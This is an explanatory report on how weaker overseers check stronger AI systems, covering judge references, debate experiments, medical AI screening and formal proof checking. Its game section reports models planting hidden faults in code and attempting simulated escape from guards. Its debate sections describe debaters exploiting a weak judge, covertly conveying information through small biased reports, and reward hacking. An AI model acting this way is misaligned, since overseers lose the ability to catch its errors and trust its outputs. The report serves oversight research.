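Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o judged responses well only on questions it could answer itself. Relying on its own wrong answer made its judgments worse. An expert's answer restored most of the lost agreement, so responses to the questions it had failed could still be marked. With expert answers, even the small Qwen2.5-7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

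The study measured ability and checking on the same questions. So although the result looks like strong support for the everyday rule, it doesn't show that a model with greater general skill in finance would be better at checking new questions.

The quality of the reference mattered more than who wrote it. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the annotators averaged 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.61 with one written by GPT-4o and verified by people, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Wrong references are a practical risk. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 answers GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark were incorrect or had invalid reasoning.

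Newer research supports giving judges references, within limits. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open models as judges. One method that used references averaged 77.7% accuracy, compared with 72.3% and 71.2% for two methods that didn't. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judge models often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The conflicting references in that study were artificial, and overruling a wrong reference can be right. The danger is that a judge will also overrule a correct reference on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

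References also exist only for questions that someone has already answered correctly. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write, clean and verify. That effort makes sense for a test used on many models, but spending it on everyday work would defeat the purpose of using an AI.

Statistical corrections can't remove the need for expert verdicts either. A developer might have a judge model grade thousands of outputs, then use a few expert verdicts to correct for the judge's biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by more than half compared with using experts alone.

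### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

Checking an answer sometimes takes less knowledge than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. During training, they regularly asked each model to name the drug and, separately, to say whether a proposed drug was the right one. All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them, and at some points they checked well above chance while producing almost no right answers. Similarly, people can recognise a name on a list that they couldn't have recalled.

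The models could also do a task well but check it poorly. After the researchers trained them on a new answer to an old question, they gave the new answer instead of the old one. But when asked to check the old answer, they still often accepted it, along with the new one. An organisation that uses a model to check facts that change, such as tax rates, should therefore include last year's answers in its tests. The training experiments covered only single facts, so they don't show whether models also learn to check a long argument before they learn to produce one.

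A checker may also help because it makes different mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* had a second model read the first model's answer and, without asking for a verdict, scored the answer by how low a probability the second model assigned to its words. Random scores would rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 50% of the time. On the MMLU exam questions, Qwen-7B's scores did so 84% of the time for answers by the far smaller Qwen-0.5B and 90% of the time for answers by OLMo-7B, a model of about the same size from a different developer, so the checker evidently did not need a big lead in ability.

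However, models of the same size differed in ability, with Qwen-7B answering 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo-7B only 56%. No checker in the study was less accurate than the model it checked, so the results can't show that a weaker overseer would do as well. A large lead did help on trivia questions (78% on average, compared with 59% for a small lead), probably because a checker can't spot a false fact if it doesn't know the true one.

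The method used to get a judgement also mattered, so a model that seems unable to check answers may just need a different one. When researchers asked the second model directly whether an MMLU answer was correct, its replies were barely better than chance (52%), but the probabilities it assigned to the same answers were informative (75%). For school-level arithmetic problems, the best method was to have the second model solve the problem and see whether the two answers matched (90%, compared with 62% for the probabilities).

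### Oversight success as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the capability gap directly by turning oversight into games. One player, the Guard, tries to catch misbehaviour or find the truth, and its opponent, the Houdini, tries to get past it. The researchers ran many pairs of models against each other and gave each model an Elo score, a rating system from chess, for its skill in each role. If the Guard's score is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard should win with probability

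1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Players with equal scores each win half the time, and a player who is 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven.

They compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They proposed that skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability until the model plays perfectly, and then stays flat again. This pattern appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, but the results for the four oversight games were more varied.

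| Game | The Guard's job | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved; debaters' scores stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model has put in a program | Attackers improved much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
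| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improved; escaping AIs hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, so at this gap the judge adds almost nothing. A Guard who played at random would almost never win the other games, so their low success rates may reflect more real oversight than debate's.

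The figures in the last column are also projections from the fitted lines, based on the assumptions that skill does not level off and that people use what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. For example, if a Guard has a 400-point advantage when both sides have the same general ability, and that advantage shrinks by one point for each point by which the Houdini is more capable, overseeing a Houdini 400 points stronger in one step would succeed 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each would succeed 76% of the time and both together 58%. Four steps of 100 points would succeed only 52% of the time, because there are more chances to fail.

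The games were also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer. More capable attackers won at Backdoor Code more often because their faults worked as intended. Those working faults were no harder to spot, which is more encouraging than the results in the table. By contrast, the honest mistakes of more capable solvers in Zhou and colleagues' study were harder to catch. How fast oversight gets worse as the gap grows seems to depend heavily on the type of error.

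### How critique, decomposition and debate work

Researchers have proposed several ways to help an overseer who is weaker than the AI. If these worked well enough, people could check work that they can't do themselves, and the everyday rule would matter less.

The simplest method is critique, in which one model gives an answer, another points out possible flaws, and the overseer checks each one before deciding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes research from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critiques sometimes described flaws that didn't exist, so an overseer who believed all of them would reject good work. The 2022 research also found that larger models gave answers that were harder to criticise, but wrote better critiques.

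Task decomposition splits a question into parts that the overseer can judge. Suppose an AI adds up 1,024 numbers, and the overseer can manage only one addition at a time. The AI splits the list in half and gives a subtotal for each half, and the overseer checks that the subtotals add up to the total. The AI splits each half again, and so on down to single numbers, which the overseer compares with the original list. Checking every step takes 1,023 additions, as many as computing the sum directly. Checking a few steps at random would probably miss a single error.

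Debate can reduce this work by adding an opponent. In the same example, a second AI says which half has the wrong subtotal. The first AI splits only that half, the opponent picks the part it disputes, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The overseer has checked ten additions and looked up one number. Later theoretical work extends this idea to much larger computations, where the overseer has to inspect only a small part.

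In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Usually, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in ordinary language, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Developers could also train AI systems by rewarding them for winning, in the hope that this would encourage honesty because exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

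### Debate experiments from 2022 to 2026

Early experiments had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about long passages that they couldn't read in full. In a 2023 experiment where debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

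These gains may come partly from the quotations. A judge who can't see the text learns something new whenever a debater quotes it, without getting better at evaluating arguments. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges of mathematics, code and logic. When the debaters had no information the judges lacked, judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering the question directly.

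Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with each answer. The two argued for two rounds before a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The table shows debate's gain over consultancy, in which the first model defended its answer without a critic. The gain is measured in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to judging right answers and judging wrong ones.

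| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |

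A judge's own ability to solve the problems did not predict whether it would benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles but gained a lot, while two judges that could solve more than half of their problems gained nothing. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge tested the critic's objections. The two judges that gained nothing checked much less for themselves once a critic had given its view, and treated that view as one more opinion to summarise.

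Where debate helped, it mainly helped judges catch wrong answers. They accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of them and rejected about as many right answers as before. Removing the second round of speeches made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with fewer speeches. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and the puzzles and programming problems differed in many ways. But before relying on a critic, a developer can easily test whether it classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

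Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Hearing both sides therefore seems to have helped people correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The five experiments with people averaged about 100 participants each, so the true figure after debate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 67%.

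Combining several people's judgements worked better. Giving some votes more weight than others raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the group methods tested significantly helped models. In groups of copies of the same model, an outnumbered judge gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, perhaps because they were less likely to make the same mistakes.

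Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so their accuracy had less room to rise than people's did and more room to fall. To find out whether people use debates better than models do, researchers would have to compare people and models with the same accuracy before the debate.

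When developers use debate for training, it may improve a model's answers while also making some of the remaining errors more convincing. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved a model's mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another 2026 experiment, debate training led to less reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing what developers want) than a standard method that uses AI feedback.

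### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the example of the 1,024 numbers, the opponent could point to the half with the wrong subtotal. But with a complicated argument, an honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose an AI gives an argument with 1,000 steps, and each step seems 99.9% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all right is only 37%, yet a judge who examines any one step will almost certainly find it convincing. In a debate, the honest debater has to pick a step to attack, and will probably pick a sound one and lose. More skill helps only if it lets someone find the flaw, and the AI that produced the argument may not know where the flaw is either.

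In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate as a possible solution. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second AI can express doubt about the whole argument without naming the faulty step. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) report in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an honest debater can win under this method with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. The proof assumes a kind of stability that real arguments may lack if a tiny change in one estimate can reverse the conclusion.

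Until someone shows that such a method works in practice, an overseer can still reject long arguments that they can't test independently, though this means rejecting some sound ones.

### Honest evidence that misleads

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who correctly argues that it is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. The verdict would be right and every statement true, but the judge might form an opinion about maintenance that nobody had examined.

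In a mathematical model of debate, a debater can convey information about a separate question without much affecting its chance of winning. In each round, one debater reports a probability, which an opponent can challenge if it is too far from the truth. The debater can shift every report slightly in one direction. Each shift is too small to challenge, but over many rounds the shifts can convey a lot of information. This result shows that the rules leave room for such behaviour, but it is not evidence that existing AI systems do this.

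Experiments on persuasion suggest that true statements can mislead people in practice, though the evidence is weak. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that persuaders who made technically true but misleading statements had 1.58 times the odds of success, which would raise a 50% chance to about 61%. In a further analysis, however, only flattery still predicted success.

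Catch rates and acceptance rates would not reveal this problem, because they count only whether the overseer reached the right verdict on the question asked. A test could also ask judges about related matters before and after the debate, to see whether their views had shifted without good reason. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a pattern across many rounds. In their model, a challenge covering 100 rounds can expose a consistent shift one tenth as large as the smallest detectable from a single report. Such a challenge takes the judge more work to settle, and it detects only shifts that keep going in the same direction.

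## Checking outputs that no human could have produced

Most overseers in these experiments, human or AI, could do at least part of the task themselves. But when an AI finds a pattern in a scan that no doctor can see, or writes a proof too long for anyone to read, overseers can't redo the work and learn little from inspecting it. They have to rely instead on an independent test or on the system's track record.

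### An ECG, an alert and a confirming scan

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Doctors use it to find abnormal rhythms and signs of a heart attack, but they can't reliably tell from it how well the heart pumps. The standard measure of pumping is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pushes out. A low ejection fraction often causes no symptoms at first, but it can lead to heart failure. AI models can estimate from an ordinary ECG whether a patient is likely to have a low ejection fraction.

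A doctor can check this estimate without finding the pattern in the ECG, because an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) measures the ejection fraction directly and does the patient no harm.

The EAGLE trial tested such a model in 2019 and 2020 on 22,641 American patients with no known heart failure. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, a later analysis, explains that the AI analysed every patient's ECG, but only clinicians in randomly chosen care teams received the results. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, these clinicians got an email suggesting an echocardiogram whenever the AI flagged a patient. They got more emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for not ordering it, but they still made the decision.

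The AI flagged about 6% of patients. Yao and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported these results in 2021:

| | Teams without alerts | Teams with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| Flagged patients newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| All patients newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Only half of the flagged patients had the scan. Many of those who did would have had it without the alert, so about one alert in nine led to an additional scan, and about one in 20 led to an additional diagnosis.

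The clinicians' choice of whom to scan may have added little. If every diagnosis came from a scan, 38% of the flagged patients scanned without an alert had a low ejection fraction. The alerts led to scans for another 11.5% of flagged patients and diagnoses for another 5%, so about 43% of the additional scans found the condition. That share should have been lower than 38% if clinicians had already been choosing the patients most likely to have it. The difference between 38% and 43% could easily be chance, but the figures suggest that many of the unscanned patients also had the condition. Nobody established whether they did, so the trial can't show how many there were or give a catch rate or an acceptance rate.

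*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* combines EAGLE with a trial of 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan and one of 1,195 women in Nigeria who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Across the three trials, AI screening raised new diagnoses by 36%, with a plausible range of 12% to 64%. In the Taiwanese trial, by Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), doctors responded to alerts mainly by asking a cardiologist to see the patient. The number of scans did not rise, but a greater share of them found a problem. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, which compares this trial with EAGLE, points out that neither was designed to show whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

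The echocardiogram settles the question because it measures a weakness the heart already has. When an AI predicts a disease that has not developed yet, even a perfect scan may find nothing.

### Predictions that take years to check

Some models estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years from a mammogram that looks normal. In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised one of them, Clairity Breast. A doctor can't check such an estimate when the model makes it, and one woman's outcome can't later show whether it was accurate. A woman with an estimated risk of 3% will probably not develop breast cancer in that time, whether her true risk is 1% or 6%.

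Researchers can check a risk model's calibration, meaning whether its estimates are right for groups. Of 1,000 people given a 3% risk, about 30 should fall ill, and the number will usually be between 20 and 40 if the estimate is right. If 60 fall ill, the estimate is probably about half the group's true risk. Smaller errors take more people to detect. If the true risk were 4%, researchers would need about 2,500 people to have an 80% chance of noticing the error.

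A model can also be right on average but wrong for everyone. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 are older women, of whom 25 fall ill, and 500 are younger women, of whom 5 fall ill. The total is 30, as predicted, but the older women's risk was 5% and the younger women's was 1%. Researchers therefore need to check calibration separately for different ages, hospitals and types of scanner, and each group has to be large enough for a reliable check.

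Acting on a prediction can make a good model look bad. If doctors gave all 1,000 people a drug that halved their risk, only about 15 would fall ill, and the model would appear to overestimate the risk. Extra scans could make it appear to underestimate it, by finding slow-growing cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Researchers can avoid both problems by running the model on archived scans of patients whose doctors never saw its predictions. This also avoids a five-year wait, during which the developer would probably replace the model. But archived scans may come from older machines and different patients, so a hospital still has to watch for changes once it starts using the model.

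A doctor with a well-calibrated risk estimate can decide whether the risk justifies the next step without identifying the pattern in the scan. If 1,000 women with a 3% five-year risk are offered an additional scan, it could find at most about 30 cancers, and fewer if some are still too small to see. Doctors are well placed to weigh that benefit against false alarms and cost, even if they could never have produced the estimate.

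### Cues that no viewer can see

A model can predict a disease well by relying on a cue that has nothing to do with it. Someone may notice if the cue is visible, such as a ruler that dermatologists tend to place beside suspicious moles, but when people can't see the cue, the model could rely on it for years without any doctor finding out.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that AI can identify patients' self-reported race from medical images. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists do no better than chance at this. The models succeed with X-rays and CT scans of several parts of the body, and even with photographs of the images on a screen. Blurring an image or adding noise makes the models less accurate, but some of the signal remains. Covering the areas that seemed to matter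 most did not remove it either. Nobody knows why the models succeed, though differences in general health and disease severity may be part of the explanation.

A model meant to detect a disease could therefore use race without its developers knowing. For example, if doctors had often missed the disease in Black patients, a model trained on their diagnoses might learn to give Black patients lower scores. It would then repeat the doctors' mistakes, and would look accurate to anyone who checked it against the same diagnoses.

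To demonstrate the problem, Hill and colleagues in 2024 trained models on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Given one patient who avoided beer and one who didn't, the beer model ranked the two correctly 73% of the time. The bean model was right 63% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. A knee X-ray doesn't show what someone eats or drinks, so the models had presumably picked up traces of other things that go with diet, such as the patient's sex or race, or the clinic that took the X-ray. The predictions also held for X-rays outside the training data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed anything wrong.

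A model could catch most pneumonia cases just by recognising which hospital each scan came from. In an invented example, one hospital X-rays mostly very ill patients, and 300 of its 1,000 scans show pneumonia. Another does routine checks, and only 10 of its 1,000 scans do. A program that flagged every scan from the first hospital and none from the second would catch 300 of the 310 cases, or 97%, and would correctly pass 990 of the 1,690 other scans, or 59%. It would do just as well on new scans from the same two hospitals, but it would have no basis for judging scans from a third.

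Real models have shown the same weakness. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* describes pneumonia models, trained on data from three hospital systems, that did far better on scans from the hospitals they were trained on than on scans from elsewhere. Testing at other hospitals therefore exposes cues specific to one hospital. Developers can also look at each hospital's results separately, which in the invented example would show that the program can't tell one patient from another within either hospital.

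Such tests won't expose a model's reliance on a cue that is the same everywhere. The models that recognised race also did so on data from outside sources, so a disease model that relied on race could pass tests at ten other hospitals. To detect this, researchers have to compare catch rates, false alarms and calibration between groups of patients, using a ground truth that doesn't depend on the diagnoses in question. They can also alter the image, for example by blacking out the lungs. If a pneumonia model still gives the same score, it wasn't using the lungs.

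### How a computer checks a proof

In mathematics, an overseer can sometimes confirm a single output decisively without understanding how anyone arrived at it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This check involves so many steps that people generally leave it to a proof assistant, a program such as Lean.

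The author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, from earlier results or from a few basic assumptions called axioms. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines an even number as twice some whole number, then writes the two numbers as 2*k* and 2*m* and their sum as 2(*k* + *m*). The kernel confirms that the sum is correct and that the result fits the definition. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The check is the same regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anybody understands it.

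In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with a short explanatory note. Reading the Lean at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

People who accept such a proof are trusting the kernel, and a bug in it could let a false theorem through. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding such bugs. Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026. Users can guard against these bugs by rechecking a proof with kernels written by other people, which are unlikely to share the same mistake. Lean now comes with four other kernels besides the official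 one.

One of the four, con-leche, has its own formal proof that what it accepts is free of contradiction, provided standard set theory is too. Claude wrote both the kernel and this proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

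Running a check on a formal proof takes little mathematical skill, although it can require a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a 96-core machine that Anthropic provided.

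### Whether the theorem is the one announced

Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what its author says it means. The Xena post gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the number type ℕ, which includes zero in Lean. This formal version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

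That mistake would do little damage, because nobody can prove a false statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, mention one way this can happen. In ordinary mathematics, an empty set of numbers has no greatest lower bound, but Lean gives it the value 0. Suppose a theorem says that a fluid first reaches infinite speed before time 1, and the formal version defines "first" as the greatest lower bound of all the times when this happens. If the fluid never reaches infinite speed, that set is empty, so Lean would put the "first" time at 0 and the theorem would hold.

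An expert can often spot such problems in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. Xena reports no known careful check of the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and calls the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a complete list, because a wrong definition would probably leave out a group and make the theorem false. A proof is weaker evidence when a wrong definition could make the theorem trivial.

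A reader may also assume that Lean has checked more than it has. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, and about 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who asked only whether the paper had a Lean check could easily have thought that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

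Even if the statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model produced a correct proof with the right factors. They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one step of the Lean version needs a stronger assumption than the same step in the written paper. The Lean check therefore establishes the theorem but doesn't show that the written argument is correct. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the argument or reuse parts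 of it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and Eigner and colleagues conclude that a person has to stay involved. But the proof covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show that AI translates ordinary papers worse than people do. A stronger reason to involve people is that an ambiguous sentence may have two reasonable readings, and only the person responsible for the claim can decide which one to test.

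Eigner and colleagues suggest that a claim's author fix its wording in writing before anyone runs a check, so that nobody can replace it with an easier one. Someone then translates the formal statement back into plain language, word for word, and compares it with the original. They also suggest changing one assumption at a time and rerunning the check. If a theorem is supposed to need an assumption but the proof still passes without it, the formal version probably differs from the intended claim. Agreement between several AI systems adds little, because they may all misread the claim in the same way.

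Papers without a formal proof need a different kind of check. OpenAI later retracted three such papers from its release because of a sign error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found significant mistakes in all 11 OpenAI papers it examined, without using a proof assistant. But because the reviewer objected to every paper, this result doesn't show that it would accept a sound one.

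### Five physicists and the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory shows how much expertise it can take to check a statement. Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* describes a long-standing problem. Physicists use the quantum version of the theory, but nobody had shown that it exists as a precise mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time).

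OpenAI announced a proof of this in October 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company described its papers as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to help others understand the results. The experts for Yang–Mills theory were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that the written material was 1,147 pages long and that the committee would publish the Lean version first.

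In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement dated 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version matched the written one. The committee did not try to rediscover the proof.

In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that OpenAI's model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the construction passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a problem no proof assistant could have detected.

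Theorems stating that something exists are especially prone to this kind of gap. Suppose someone promises to prove that there is a prime number between 200 and 210, but the formal statement requires only an odd number in that range. The number 205 satisfies the formal statement even though it is 5 × 41, and there are no primes between 200 and 210. An expert closes such a gap by adding requirements until only the intended object can meet them. Here that means adding the word "prime", but for a quantum field theory, someone has to know which properties distinguish it from every other theory that might fit the description.

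None of the five had managed to prove the result, but they knew what a proof would have to show. Most mathematicians could not have done this check. Ability to do the task therefore mattered less than knowledge of the subject, which people usually acquire by working on such tasks. We can't tell from this case how reliable the committee was, because it caught one weakness and nobody knows whether it missed others.

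Checking the proof took time, and the committee drew a good deal of criticism for keeping it private meanwhile. The members still thought a short delay was useful, because they could then publish a result together with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they decided that physicists should agree on such a policy openly, and that they would withhold nothing until then. So on 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed. Other researchers could then help check it, but had to keep in mind that nobody had yet confirmed what it proves.

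### Rules that assume a person can check

Some software that advises doctors is exempt from US regulation as a medical device. It must meet four criteria, one of which is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. In guidance from January, the FDA (2026) recommends that such software explain in plain language how it works, what data its developers used and how well it did in clinical studies. The FDA also recommends that it show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing.

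The guidance describes automation bias as a limit on human review and notes that urgency makes it worse. The FDA therefore does not accept that doctors can independently review the basis for recommendations from software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions. According to the National Law Review, earlier guidance dealt with such software mainly under another criterion, and the 2026 version shifts much of the emphasis to whether doctors can review that basis.

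Software that analyses medical images or ECG patterns can't qualify for the exemption from FDA oversight, however well its results are explained. This includes programs that detect a weak heart from an ECG or predict cancer from a mammogram. Under the rule, a doctor's review of these programs' output doesn't replace regulation.

But the FDA draws the boundary by type of data, not by what doctors can see. A program that marks an obvious tumour on a scan also remains a device. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts future heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, if it meets the other criteria. No doctor can see future heart disease in that information. The doctor can review whether the inputs are right, whether the method makes sense and how well it has worked for similar patients, which mostly amounts to checking the system's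 track record.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems take effect in stages.

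In the US, a doctor's ability to review the software can be a reason for the regulator to exempt it. The EU requires human oversight in addition to other safeguards, including rules on accuracy and testing. If the human check turns out to be weak, those rules should still give a European patient some protection, while an American patient may have less if the software was exempt.

Neither rule sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that people must catch. The FDA's recommendations list the information software should provide, and Article 14 lists what overseers should be able to do, so a developer could follow either without knowing how many wrong outputs people would catch. For a prediction that no person can make, "interpreting the output correctly" can only mean knowing how often it is right and what to do next. A hospital that takes the rules seriously would have to measure that itself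 or ask the developer for evidence.

### Choosing a check

The best option is a test that shows whether the individual output is correct, no matter who runs it, such as checking a formal proof. People should then spend their time checking whether the test matches the claim. This requires someone who knows the subject well, and they should see the definitions as well as the main result. For a long proof, this may mean reading 5,000 lines instead of several million.

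If no such test exists, a follow-up measurement may be nearly as good. It must be independent of the AI's data, as an echocardiogram is of an ECG, and the condition must already be detectable. When the measurement is cheap and harmless, an organisation could order it for every flagged case instead of asking clinicians to guess which flags are right. The EAGLE results suggest that this would find more patients with weak hearts but would also require more scans. A risky follow-up, such as surgery to take a tissue sample, needs stronger evidence first.

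The organisation should also test some cases that the AI did not flag, or it won't learn what the AI misses. The sample has to be large. If 1% of unflagged patients have the condition, testing 50 of them will find no cases about 60% of the time.

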